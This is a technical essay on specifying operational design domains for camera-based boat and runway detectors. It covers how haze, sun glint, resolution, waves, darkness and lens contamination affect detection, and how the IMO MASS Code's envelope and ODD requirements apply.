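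Their initial dataset failed this requirement because 70% of the objects were in a narrow area around the centre. To correct this, the team surrounded each image with copies of background, then cut out a random 640 by 640 pixel window that contained the drone. They also combined images into mosaics and varied the brightness. The final dataset was more than three times as large as the first, and the drones were evenly spread.

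Moving a drone to the corner of an image meets the requirement on position, but it adds no new drone, sky or camera. Belcaid and colleagues point out that several real images of one intrusion are dependent data and count as only one intrusion. The same is true of their cut-outs, so the dataset grows more than the evidence in it does.

The problem with their check on object size is its units. The requirement is for 95% of objects to be between 20 and 100 square pixels, but the team reports compliance because almost 95% of the boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. A 100 by 100 box has an area of 10,000 square pixels. Perhaps they wrote the requirement in square pixels but meant the length of a side. A reader can't tell, and a limit on images, like a limit on rain, is less useful when its unit is unclear.

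A distant aeroplane can look like a drone, and the difference is hard to describe in pixels. Belcaid and colleagues also suggest forbidding installation near airports, which makes these confusing images rare and is a condition anyone can check on a map.

### Which kinds of data point the domain contains

A requirement to cover the ODD leaves open which data points a developer should collect, test or keep out. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, answer this by classifying data points according to where they lie relative to the ODD. Applied to the supply boat, their categories come out as follows:

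| Category | Supply-boat example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the limits | Visibility 6 km, waves 40 cm | Train on a sample, and show that the model also works on data it has not seen |
| Edge case: one attribute at its limit | Visibility 2 km, waves 40 cm | Test for correct behaviour at the limit |
| Feasible corner case: several attributes at their limits | Visibility 2 km, waves 1 m | Test for correct behaviour at the combination |
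| Outlier: outside the ODD | Visibility 600 m | Keep out of training and away from the model; review in case the ODD is wrong |
| Inlier: inside only because of a data error | Visibility 600 m, recorded as 6,000 m | Keep out of training; cross-check against an independent source |
| Novelty: inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the ODD had one more attribute | Glitter towards a low sun, with visibility and waves within limits | Keep out of training; search for missing attributes during development |

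(Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case as having "at least one" attribute at its limit, which would include every edge case. Their examples have two.)

A data point's category depends on whether it is judged against the domain of the learned component or that of the model inside it. In the main example, the component has to handle take-offs from airfields between 1,300 feet below sea level and 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data from below sea level to train on, so the model's domain starts at sea level. A take-off at sea level is at the limit of the model's domain. A take-off from 1,300 feet below is an outlier for the model but still within the component's domain, so something other than the model has to handle it.

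Novelties are the hardest category. In the take-off example, the ODD lists altitude and airspeed but omits air temperature. On a warm day, the model receives an input that looks normal but is wrong for the situation. Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect this, because if developers had known of a measurable feature that revealed the problem, they would have included it in the ODD. For the same reason, it is hard to meet their requirement that novelties be kept out of the training data. Their argument is convincing for monitors that check named attributes, but a monitor that compares whole images with the training data could still detect a difference without the missing attribute being named.

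The categories also apply more cleanly to altitude and airspeed than to images. A photograph taken at exactly 2 kilometres of visibility is an edge case in the boat's ODD, but the image may look ordinary if every craft in it is close to the camera. Kaakai and colleagues allow brightness, contrast and blur as attributes for optical sensors, and a developer could define edge cases in those. But an image can then be an edge case in the boat's ODD and nominal in its image attributes, or the reverse, so tests at one level do not replace tests at the other.

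### An audit of the runway images

Cappi and colleagues' dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), covers the landing cone. However, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, or about 64%, were inside the stated ODD. The other 4,344 came from positions or attitudes beyond at least one of the six ranges.

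Dario and colleagues could check only the cone, because LARD includes the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day for each synthetic image, but not the weather or lighting. Checking the remaining conditions could only lower the share of images that meet them all, though probably not by much, since the generator produced only fair weather.

Images from just outside the cone may do no harm. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's domain to be larger than the system's for robustness, and the count does not show whether the extra images make the detector better or worse. But a developer who described LARD's training set as a sample of the ODD would be wrong about more than a third of it. Under the draft standard, traceability should run in both directions, so that the data cover the ODD and undesirable data are removed, but a plot of a well-filled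 cone shows only coverage.

Dario and colleagues removed the images that fell outside the domain before training their own detector. They could identify these images because the generator had stored the aircraft's position with every image. LARD's real photographs, taken from landing videos, have no measured distance to the runway, only the time left until landing, which is a rough substitute. Nobody could therefore repeat the audit on them in the same way. A dataset of harbour photographs without weather records would have the same weakness.

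### Whether a learned component's domain can have a boundary

One could argue from these difficulties that trying to define a domain for a learned component is misguided. On this argument, the domain cannot have a boundary, because a boundary needs a specification and developers use learned models where nobody can write a full one.

Dario and colleagues come close to the first premise when they write that, in most cases, developers use machine learning because they lack an operational domain they can specify well. EASA says more cautiously that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. The premise is false as a general claim. Belcaid and colleagues mention earlier certification work on a collision-avoidance system whose domain consists of five numbers, which are easy to set limits on. The premise is much more plausible for a detector that must recognise boats.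 Runways are in between, because international standards fix their markings but not the land around them.

The second premise is true only in a weak sense. To draw a boundary, a developer needs a rule for deciding what is inside it, but the rule does not have to describe the contents. For the landing cone, instruments can show whether the aircraft is within six ranges, even if nobody can say what the runway will look like from there.

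The argument therefore uses "specification" in two senses. Developers lack a description of appearances, or of the function from pixels to boxes, whereas defining a boundary requires a set of conditions. Dario and colleagues make this reply themselves, saying that operating conditions can still be written as constraints on position, speed or weather. Cappi and colleagues add that although the full range of real-world conditions cannot be specified, designers can choose a part of it and ensure that the system operates only there.

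The reply rescues the system's ODD, but it does less for the images. Write $c$ for the conditions named in the ODD and $h$ for everything else that affects the picture, such as the shape of a hull, the colour of its paint or a drop of water on the lens. If $g$ stands for the camera, the images that can occur inside the ODD are

$$\{\,g(c,h) : c \in ODD,\ h \in H\,\},$$

where $H$ is the set of all those other circumstances. The ODD limits $c$ and leaves $h$ free. The set has a boundary in principle, but it is the "unexploitable" set that Cappi and colleagues started from, and one set of conditions yields an enormous number of different images.

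This matters because the detector's performance also depends on $h$. Suppose the boat's detector finds 95% of motorboats and 50% of kayaks in daylight, with good visibility and low waves. Its recall is 90.5% where nine in ten craft are motorboats and the rest are kayaks, but 72.5% where half are kayaks, even though the conditions and the ODD are the same. The owners could add the share of kayaks to the specification, but recall on kayaks would still depend on details such as their colour or whether the paddlers sit upright.

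Limits on image properties such as brightness and contrast are not enough to define the domain, since a picture with a kayak and a picture without one can have the same brightness and contrast. The image alone also cannot always show whether the operating conditions are met. A runway 60 metres wide seen from 7,008 metres has the same width in pixels as a 45-metre runway seen from 5,256 metres, yet the first aircraft is outside the landing cone and the second is just inside. Dario and colleagues therefore expect most ODD monitors to need sensors besides the camera.

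A learned component's domain can therefore have a boundary, but a boundary on conditions does not by itself limit the detector's errors. Any performance figure for the ODD also depends on the mix of images, so a developer should state that mix along with the ranges. Cappi and colleagues' requirements can specify distributions as well as ranges, and can allow for different weather at Toulouse and Montreal. But developers can only specify distributions for features they have thought of. For the rest, they depend on having collected images in the places where the system will work.

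## What sea and weather do to a camera image

Engineers can use camera geometry to convert limits on an aircraft's position into limits on pixels. At sea, they can use optics to do this for some conditions, such as haze, but hardly at all for others, such as salt on the lens. An ODD like the supply boat's often omits the quantities needed for the conversion.

### Haze and fog

Droplets and particles in the air scatter some of a distant boat's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter other daylight into it, so the boat fades towards the brightness of the haze. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, express this with Koschmieder's law:

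$$g = f\,t + A(1-t)$$

Here $g$ is the brightness that the camera records for a point on the boat, $f$ is the brightness of that point in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, and $t$ is the fraction of light that gets through. In uniform haze $t = e^{-\sigma d}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\sigma$, the extinction coefficient, is larger in thicker haze. The contrast of a boat against a hazy horizon is $(g-A)/A$, which works out as

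$$C = C_0\,e^{-\sigma d},$$

with $C_0$ for the contrast in clear air.

Meteorological visibility $V$ is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to a fixed small fraction of its original value. With a threshold of 5%, $V = \ln(20)/\sigma \approx 3.0/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the extinction coefficient of the air. If visibility is 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres), an object 1 nautical mile away keeps $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, of its contrast.

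Whether the 22% of contrast left at 1 nautical mile is enough depends on how much the boat stands out at close range. Suppose a detector needs a 5% difference in brightness, and at close range a white hull is 50% brighter than the horizon behind it and a grey hull is 10% darker. At 1 nautical mile, the white hull still differs by 11%, but the grey one differs by only 2%, too little to detect. The detector would lose the grey boat beyond about 0.5 nautical miles and the white one beyond about 1.5.

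A visibility limit also has to state its contrast threshold. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (Feng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2%, the smallest contrast the human eye is supposed to notice, which gives $V = 3.9/\sigma$. Air with a visibility of 2 kilometres at the 5% threshold has a visibility of 2.6 kilometres at 2%.

Feng and colleagues measured what haze does to a detector by rendering the same ships, positions and camera views in a simulator and changing only the haze. The detector, YOLO11, had learned from real images of ships near Singapore. Its score, mAP50, summarizes precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over the classes of object, with 1 as a perfect score. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The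 researchers also tested six programs that try to remove haze from an image. IPC did best at most visibilities:

| Visibility | mAP50 on the hazy images | mAP50 after IPC |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.078 | 0.314 |
| 500 m | 0.156 | 0.451 |
| 800 m | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| 1,000 m | 0.466 | 0.622 |
| 2,000 m | 0.587 | 0.681 |
| 4,000 m | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The score is about 16% lower at 2,000 metres of visibility than at 4,000, and it collapses between 800 and 500. These figures are the best available example of the evidence that could support a visibility limit for a ship's camera, but the table alone can't set that limit, because contrast depends on distance relative to visibility. The same detector would give a different curve if the simulated ships were nearer or farther away.

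Feng and colleagues convert scores back into metres of visibility. After IPC, images at 800 metres of visibility score 0.588, about the same as untreated images at 2,000 metres, and the researchers suggest that traffic controllers could relax restrictions accordingly. This seems unsafe, because a detector can have the same average score on both sets of images but miss different vessels. A program that sharpens large ships could raise the score to 0.588 without making a small grey boat any easier to detect.

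*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to real images. The score of a drone detector trained on clear images fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with the steepest losses in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images as well raised the score at every fog level but lowered it by 9.1% in clear air, and the score still collapsed in extreme fog. A test with only two conditions, "clear" and "foggy", would miss the narrow range in which the detector stops being reliable.

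### Sun glint

Flat water reflects the sun as a mirror does, in one spot. Waves break the mirror into small facets, and every facet with the right tilt sends sunlight into the camera. In the 1950s the oceanographers Charles Cox and Walter Munk used aerial photographs of this glitter to relate the steepness of the facets to the wind:

$$s^2 \approx 0.003 + 0.00512\,W$$

Here $s^2$ is the mean square slope of the surface and $W$ is the wind speed in metres per second. A typical slope, $s$, is therefore 0.12 (about 7 degrees) in a 2 m/s wind and 0.23 (about 13 degrees) in a 10 m/s wind.

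For water directly below the sun in the image, a wave facet produces glint when its tilt is half the difference between the sun's elevation and the angle at which the camera looks down. Small craft tend to appear near the horizon, where that angle may be 1 degree. Glint there requires a tilt of 19.5 degrees when the sun is 40 degrees up, but only 2 degrees when the sun is 5 degrees up.

If the slopes follow a bell curve that is the same in all directions, the density of facets with tilt $\beta$ is proportional to

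$$\frac{1}{s^2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\tan^2\beta}{s^2}\right).$$

Under the 40-degree sun, an increase in wind from 2 to 10 m/s multiplies the suitably tilted facets near the horizon by about 300. Under the 5-degree sun, the same increase cuts them to about a quarter, because the wind replaces gentle slopes with steep ones. The remaining glitter may still be bright enough to saturate the sensor, and it covers a wider strip of water. (The formula ignores waves that hide one another, which matters most near the horizon, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.)

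No single wind limit can control glint. A limit on sun elevation alone doesn't work either, since it would ban evening trips with the sun astern. When the sun is low, glint depends strongly on direction. If the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, a wave facet near the horizon and 10 degrees to the side of the sun would need a tilt of almost 60 degrees to reflect sunlight into the camera, and very few facets are that steep. The glitter forms a column that widens towards the boat, and a kayak inside it can disappear while another slightly to the side remains visible.

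Sunlight also affects the image outside the column. Muhovič and Perš (2025) report in *MULTIAQUA* that direct sunlight increases the contrast of the whole scene and can hide important objects in its darkest areas as well as its brightest. When their camera faced the sun, glare covered even large objects almost completely, and annotators had to rely on neighbouring frames or other sensors.

The rule that the supply boat must steer at least 45 degrees away from the sun keeps the sun at or beyond the edge of the image if the camera covers 90 degrees. A usable limit would also specify the sun elevation and wind speed at which the rule applies, for example when the sun is below 20 degrees and the wind is above 4 m/s. These thresholds are invented, and developers would have to find the real ones by measuring recall.

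### Too few pixels

A 6-metre boat at a distance of 1 nautical mile (1,852 metres) spans 0.19 degrees. An image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees has about 21 pixels per degree on average, so the boat covers about 4 pixels. An ordinary lens gives fewer pixels per degree in the middle of the image than at the edges. The boat's width in the middle is $w = fW/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length (960 pixels here), $W$ is the boat's length and $Z$ is its distance, which gives about 3 pixels. A hull 1.5 metres high covers less than one pixel vertically.

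In COCO, a widely used benchmark for object detectors, an object counts as small if its area is below 32 by 32 pixels. Beyond 180 metres, a 6-metre boat seen from the side is less than 32 pixels long in the middle of the supply boat's image. At 10 knots, the supply boat would cover that distance in 35 seconds.

Better cameras extend this limit. In *Bridging XLUUV and MASS*, Rethfeldt, Klein and colleagues designed a camera system for a 26-metre uncrewed submarine that also travels on the surface. Its three cameras, mounted on a 7-metre mast, produce 58.8 megapixels in total. They calculate that a container ship 33.5 metres wide covers about 35 pixels at 5 kilometres, and that a pleasure craft 4 metres wide falls below 32 pixels at about 650 metres.

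These pixels help only if they reach the network. Many detectors first shrink an image to a fixed size, and reducing 1,920 pixels to 640 would leave the boat at 1 nautical mile with a single pixel. Rethfeldt and colleagues instead cut each image into overlapping slices, run the detector on every slice and merge the boxes. This preserves small objects but multiplies the computation. A specification should therefore state how many pixels the target covers at the network's input, not the camera's resolution.

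Small objects remained the main difficulty in this year's maritime detection contest, according to *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026). One task used thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters, in which 63.4% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Objects such as buoys had a median size of about 8 by 19 pixels. The winning entry scored 0.827 when a predicted box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 50%, but 0.487 when the score also included stricter thresholds of up to 95%. If a box is 8 pixels wide, an error of one or two pixels can make it miss the stricter thresholds.

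The winner combined six models and took about 100 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. The organizers' baseline handled 32 images per second and scored 0.314 on the stricter measure. A boat at 10 knots travels about 500 metres in 100 seconds, so the winning score is weak evidence of how well a detector could perform on board.

### Roll, pitch and waves

When the supply boat pitches by 10 degrees, the horizon moves about 170 pixels up or down in its camera image. Rethfeldt and colleagues required their system to tolerate tilts of up to 20 degrees in either direction, and they relied on a tall field of view instead of a mechanical stabilizer to keep distant boats in the picture. Most objects in their recordings were close to the horizon, which suggests that software could find the horizon and search a narrow band around it.

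Motion during the exposure is harder to correct. If the boat pitches at 10 degrees per second and the camera exposes for 10 milliseconds, the image smears vertically by 1.7 pixels, which is more than the height in the image of the 6-metre boat at 1 nautical mile. At dusk, an exposure of 50 milliseconds would smear it by 8 pixels. The limit should therefore apply to the rate of rotation multiplied by the exposure time. Wave height alone doesn't determine the rate of rotation, because short waves shake a twelve-metre boat much more quickly than a long swell of the same height.

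Pitch also affects distance estimates. A single camera can estimate an object's distance from how far below the horizon the object meets the water. If the supply boat's camera is 3 metres above the sea, an object 1 nautical mile away meets the water only 1.6 pixels below the horizon, so a one-pixel error can more than double the estimate.

Waves can also hide an object completely. A kayaker whose head is 80 centimetres above the water sits in a trough, 10 metres behind the crest of a 1-metre wave. From 500 metres away, the line of sight from the supply boat's camera over the crest drops only 5 centimetres before it reaches the kayaker, so it passes above their head. From a camera 7 metres up, the line would drop another 8 centimetres, which is still too little to bring the kayaker into view. At 50 metres, the line from the lower camera would drop half a metre, and the kayaker's head and shoulders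 would be visible.

The kayaker can therefore disappear from some frames while the boat is still within its 1-metre wave limit. A limit that accounted for this would be defined by wave height relative to the height of the smallest object the boat must detect, and would include a maximum number of consecutive frames in which the detector may miss that object. Recall measured on single images would count each of these frames as a miss only if the annotators labelled the hidden kayak.

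### Whitecaps and wakes

Breaking crests can look like boats, since a patch of foam can be as bright as a small white hull and cover as many pixels. On the Beaufort wind scale, scattered whitecaps appear at force 3 (3.4 to 5.4 m/s) and are numerous by force 5 (8.0 to 10.7 m/s). *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists ripples, clouds and wakes among the causes of both false and missed detections at sea.

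A moving boat's wake is often larger than its hull, and a detector can learn to rely on the wake. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) examines whether a detector's confidence comes from the hull or the wake, and proposes a training method that discourages decisions based on the wake alone. A detector that relies on the wake could do well on test images of moving boats but would be weakest on a drifting kayak, which has no wake and cannot easily get out of the way.

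### Spray, salt and ice on the lens

A drop on the window in front of a camera bends the light passing through it and blurs part of the view. By the projection formula, a drop 3 millimetres across and 20 millimetres in front of the supply boat's lens affects a patch of the image about 140 pixels wide. At a distance of 1 nautical mile, that patch covers a strip of sea about 280 metres across.

Dried spray leaves salt, which scatters light over a larger area and reduces contrast. The effect is worst towards the sun, where there is most light to scatter. Salt also stays on the glass after the wind has dropped, so the boat can be well within its wind and wave limits while much of its camera's view is obscured. A specification needs to include the share of the view that is obstructed and the location of the obstruction, since a drop over the sky does less harm than one on the horizon. Weather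 data can't provide this information, but software can look for signs of an obstruction in the images.

In winter, water may freeze on the camera. The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute's *Enabling Harbor to Harbor Autonomous Situational Awareness in Sea Ice Conditions* (2023) lists icing among the causes of poor sensor performance and recommends heating external sensors.

### Night

In the dark, less light reaches the camera, but its electronic noise remains. Longer exposures collect more light but increase motion blur. Bright lamps saturate the pixels around them, and their reflections stretch across the water towards the camera. Another vessel may be visible only as two or three points of light, possibly in front of a lit town, and a detector trained on hulls has not learned to recognise them.

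PAS 1883 defines "night" as below 1 lux. A full moon can provide about 0.2 lux and a clear moonless sky about 0.001, so the available light can vary by a factor of about 200 within this band, even without harbour lamps.

Muhovič and Perš measured how night affects models that label every pixel as water, sky, fixed obstacle or moving obstacle. They trained the models only on daytime images from a river, a lake and the Adriatic coast of Slovenia, and tested them on 200 images from a river at night. They scored each type of region by its overlap with the annotators' labels (shared area divided by combined area), with 100 as a perfect match.

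| Model, trained only by day | Day, average | Night, average | Night, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 94.3 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
| Colour, thermal and lidar | 88.8 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| The same sensors with changed training | 93.6 | 74.3 | 37.3 |

The extra sensors alone did not help with moving obstacles. The model had learned to rely on colour images, which were good enough by day, and continued to do so in the dark. The researchers changed the training so that the model received each example twice, once with the colour image replaced by zeros, and had to learn from the other two sensors. They also added separate outputs for the two groups of sensors. The resulting model did slightly better at night when it received no colour image.

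The drop from 94.3 to 38.2 probably overstates the effect of darkness. The daytime test images came from the same recordings as the training images and may have closely resembled them, whereas the night images all came from one separate recording. The annotators also used the thermal camera to label the night images, which may favour models that use it. Even so, the best version of this model scored only 37.3 on moving obstacles, the objects a boat most needs to avoid.

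### What changes with a thermal camera

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it needs no light. Sun glint also affects it less than it affects a colour camera. *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that thermal images show ships more clearly than colour images do in strong reflections, and usually preserve more complete outlines in fog.

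In a thermal image, contrast comes from differences in apparent temperature. A warm engine stands out, but a plastic kayak may be almost as warm as the water around it. Cai and colleagues describe fishing boats as having weak thermal signatures. Colour and brightness in daylight don't predict thermal contrast, so a white boat and a grey boat may look the same.

A visibility limit doesn't apply to a thermal camera either, because it concerns visible light. Thermal radiation has a wavelength of about 10 micrometres and passes easily through haze made of much smaller particles, but fog droplets as large as the wavelength or larger scatter it. Two fogs with a visibility of 600 metres can therefore give a thermal camera very different ranges. Liu and colleagues note that heavy rain also weakens the signal.

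Thermal cameras also usually have fewer pixels. Liu and colleagues give 640 by 512 as a typical resolution. At that resolution, a camera with a 90-degree field of view shows the 6-metre boat at 1 nautical mile as a single pixel. A lens with a narrower field of view would put more pixels on the boat but cover less of the sea.

Cai and colleagues collected 2,313 pairs of colour and thermal images from the Chinese coast and trained a model to outline ships using both. On the same 100-point scale as the night tests, it scored 81.7 on sand dredgers and 59.3 on cargo ships, but only 32.1 on speedboats and 28.9 on fishing boats, so small craft remain difficult even with both cameras. The researchers sorted the scenes into normal, foggy, dark and strongly reflecting, but did not report separate scores for these groups, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from fog or glare.

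### Sea ice

A white hull that stands out against dark water may have little contrast against snow-covered ice, and floating pieces of ice can resemble small craft. According to the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute, winter also brings long periods of darkness and a very low sun, which causes reflections and extreme variations in light and contrast.

The institute and its partners mounted a colour camera and a thermal camera on the icebreaker *Sampo* in the Bay of Bothnia. They trained a network to find ice, water, buoys and the open tracks that ships leave behind. The network was poor at finding buoys, partly because few images contained any and some of those lacked labels. It detected the tracks better in colour images than in thermal ones, but it also produced more false patches in them. The project concluded that the network can find tracks as accurately from thermal images alone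 as from colour images, which is hard to reconcile with this description.

All the images were taken in clear daylight, so the project could not test its expectation that thermal cameras help at night. The supply boat's specification does not currently include anything about ice, so the first number to add would be the share of the water covered by ice. The type of ice, snow cover and sun elevation would matter too.

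### What public datasets leave out

A developer needs images labelled with the conditions at the time to set these limits. Feng and colleagues compared ten sets of hazy images, three of them maritime, and only their own maritime set, which is simulated, gives visibility in metres. A developer could use the other two maritime sets to test whether a detector works in haze, but not to find the visibility at which it fails.

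Other gaps come from how people collect images. Muhovič and Perš recorded about 12 hours over six days, in weather from very sunny to overcast, without rain or snow. They note that collecting images in darkness or bad weather can be difficult and dangerous. Cai and colleagues' shore-based cameras recorded fog, darkness and glare, but a camera on land doesn't roll, pitch or get hit by spray from the bow. Public data on sea ice was so scarce that the Finnish project had to collect its own, but a mild winter left too little ice near Helsinki.

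Developers can reconstruct some of the missing labels afterwards. Muhovič and Perš stored the boat's position and heading with most of their recordings, so anyone who also knows when a recording was made can calculate where the sun was. They had no wind sensor, so they would need weather records to apply a glint limit that includes wind speed. They also set aside a test set of images with strong glare and reflections, but their published maritime scores compare only day and night.

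Developers can fill other gaps with artificial weather. Liu and colleagues describe models that add rain to a clear image as a layer of bright streaks, and snow as a mask that partly replaces the image. Developers can then apply darkness, rain and haze one after another to create combinations that nobody has photographed. *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Leuven, who applied 15 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and fog, and concluded that current real-time detectors for autonomous boats were not robust to them. Real rain also roughens the water, dims the daylight and wets the lens, so a detector that copes with added streaks may still fail in real rain.

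Scores in each condition also depend on the model. A second contest tested models on outlining objects and water in images from boats, and Kiefer and colleagues split its results by illumination, reflections, rain and fog. The overall ranking held in most conditions, but the two best entries beat the strongest specialized maritime model at night and in heavy reflections, even though that model scored higher overall. A limit derived from one model's results may therefore be too strict or too loose for its replacement.

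### Why Beaufort force, sea state and visibility codes predict so little

A camera's performance depends on the direction of the light and on the target's contrast and size. An ODD defined only by the standard codes for wind, waves and visibility would omit all three. These codes are convenient attributes because mariners and forecasters already use them, but they describe conditions for a ship or for a person looking out from it.

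Beaufort force 5 means a wind of 8.0 to 10.7 m/s, for which the Cox–Munk relation gives a mean square surface slope of 0.044 to 0.058. The Beaufort force is therefore a fair guide to the roughness of open water. But glint also depends on where the sun is relative to the camera, so a boat that turns around can go from severe glint to almost none without any change in the wind.

Sea state 3, or "slight", covers waves of 0.5 to 1.25 metres, which includes the height at which a kayaker starts to disappear in the troughs. These are significant wave heights, the average of the highest third of the waves, and the highest wave in a thousand may be nearly twice as high. The sea state code doesn't specify wave period, so it doesn't determine how quickly the camera pitches.

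In British marine forecasts, "poor" visibility means anything from 1,000 metres to 2 nautical miles. By the contrast law, an object 1 nautical mile away keeps 0.4% of its contrast when visibility is 1,000 metres and 22% when it is 2 nautical miles. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the detector's score rises from 0.466 to almost 0.7 over roughly the same range.

Visibility codes are also based on human eyesight. Rethfeldt and colleagues put the finest detail that a person can resolve at 0.0078 degrees, whereas a pixel in the supply boat's image covers 0.047 degrees on average, six times as much. In clear air, a boat that a sailor can see may therefore be only a grey pixel or two in the camera image. ISO 16273, the standard for night-vision equipment on ships, requires that a human observer be able to detect a specified target nine times out of ten, according to BSH's *REPORT OF THE MARKET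 SURVEY OF MARITIME ELECTRO-OPTICAL SENSORS AND AI ASSISTANCE*. A detector may not find the same target in the same image. The collision regulations require a proper lookout, but Rethfeldt and colleagues point out that the rules give no values or tolerances that an engineer could apply to a camera.

Suppose the forecast is force 4, sea state 3 and good visibility. With the sun behind the supply boat, a white 12-metre cruiser passes side-on at 200 metres and spans 58 pixels in the boat's camera image. An hour later, on the way back, the codes for wind, sea state and visibility are the same, but a grey kayak 400 metres ahead is pointing straight at the boat from within the sun's glitter on the water. The kayak is 60 centimetres wide and spans 1.4 pixels.

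## How the domain of an autonomous ship is specified

If a ship's camera needs limits on sun angle, target size and salt on the glass, the documents that an authority approves must include them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes what those documents should contain for cargo ships in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July.

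The code is voluntary for now because the IMO wants to gather experience with it (IMO, 2026). The committee is due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan that phase. The agency expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The code applies to cargo ships under the SOLAS convention on safety at sea. The resolution also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which could include the twelve-metre supply boat.

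### What the code requires of a lookout

Under Chapter 16 of the code, on navigation, an autonomous navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", which means continuously monitoring all the information needed for safe navigation, analysing the situation and predicting how it will develop. The chapter contains no provisions on cameras, radar or a lookout as such. The code sets goals and avoids prescribing technology, so it gives no distance at which the system must detect a kayak.

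Under the chapter, ships must comply with the collision regulations, which require a lookout by sight and hearing as well as by all other available means. The code leaves open whether a camera with a trained detector counts as sight.

An annex has a template for the "concept of operations", the document that describes the ship to the authority. Its suggested limits cover wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, currents, day or night, and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. These are mostly the standard quantities that predict a camera's performance poorly. The template doesn't include limits on the direction of the sun, the state of the camera window, or the size and contrast of the smallest craft, though a developer can add them.

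The chapter on software requires all software to have an explicit and well-defined ODD and to perform consistently in varied circumstances. It has no separate rules for trained models. Owners should also re-evaluate the concept of operations whenever the software changes. Retraining a detector should count as a software change, because new weights alone can alter the conditions in which it works.

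### The ship's envelope and the system's domain

The code uses an operational envelope (OE) for the whole ship and ODDs for the systems on board. The OE describes the ship's capabilities and limitations, including its functions, where it operates, its environmental limits, and the division of tasks between people and automation. It also contains the ODDs of all relevant systems, so a ship has one OE and may have many ODDs.

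The code defines an ODD as the range in which a system can operate as intended. Designers should base it on a risk assessment and record the conditions and limits for safe operation, foreseeable malfunctions, the extent of human interaction, and what the system needs before anyone switches it on.

The IMO's definition of an ODD includes "internal events, such as component or subsystem failure or degradation", as well as weather and geography. SAE's definition for road vehicles covers operating conditions, and SAE treats system failures separately. If dried salt covers a third of the supply boat's camera window on a clear, calm day, the camera is inside its ODD but working badly under SAE's definition, while the salt can put it outside its ODD under the IMO's.

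The wider definition suits a ship's camera because it requires the system to check the camera's own condition. But if "degradation" included the detector failing to recognise a boat, it would create the same loophole as excluding stray pedestrians from a motorway system's ODD. An ODD should therefore include only internal conditions that the crew or the equipment can establish without knowing whether the detector is right, such as the frame rate or the share of the window covered by salt.

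The definition also leaves unclear what it means for an ODD to "include" a failure. A system with two overlapping cameras might work as intended after losing one but not after losing both. Losing one camera would then be a failure inside the ODD, and losing both would take the system outside it. A specification has to state, for each failure it lists, whether the system remains inside the ODD.

### When the camera leaves its domain

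An autonomous or remotely operated system should stay within its ODD and "be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". If the system leaves its ODD but the ship as a whole can continue within its OE, the code calls the deviation a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay within its OE, it should enter a predefined fallback state. A deviation beyond that should trigger a contingency plan.

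So far the supply boat has used only its camera to find other craft, so the camera's limits have also been the boat's limits. Suppose the owners add a radar and an operator ashore. They then test the boat at 5 knots on radar alone and approve operating this way on the open part of the route, but not in the harbour.

| Situation on the open route | Camera | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility 6 km | Inside its ODD | Inside its OE, at 10 knots |
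| Fog, visibility 600 m | Outside its ODD | Degraded state: inside its OE, at 5 knots on radar |
| Fog, and the radar fails | Outside its ODD | Fallback state: stops, holds its position and notifies the operator |
| Fog, no radar, and the engine fails near rocks | Outside its ODD | Contingency plan: drops anchor and the operator calls a tug |

In the second row, the boat can stay within its OE only because the owners planned for fog. The OE should indicate where the ship can operate safely in "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states", and fog is easy to foresee in an archipelago. Without an approved way of continuing on radar, the boat would have left its OE as soon as the fog set in.

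Radar is also a limited substitute. A plastic kayak reflects little of the radar signal, so a test with steel workboats would not justify relying on radar where people paddle. Radar does not provide a lookout by sight either, regardless of what the owners write in the OE.

The reason the camera left its ODD also matters. Under the code, designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Fog, darkness and glare barely affect the radar, but heavy rain weakens both the radar signal and the camera image, and waves can hide a small craft from both. An OE that allows the boat to continue on radar whenever the camera is outside its ODD would therefore be too permissive. The owners should list the causes separately and approve radar for fog or glare without automatically approving it for heavy rain.

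The operator ashore can't fill every gap either. Under the code, the people responsible for the ship should always be able and prepared to take over from the automation, and should get an alert when a critical system exceeds its ODD or is about to. But if the supply boat's operator sees the water through the boat's own camera, fog or salt degrades the image for both the operator and the detector.

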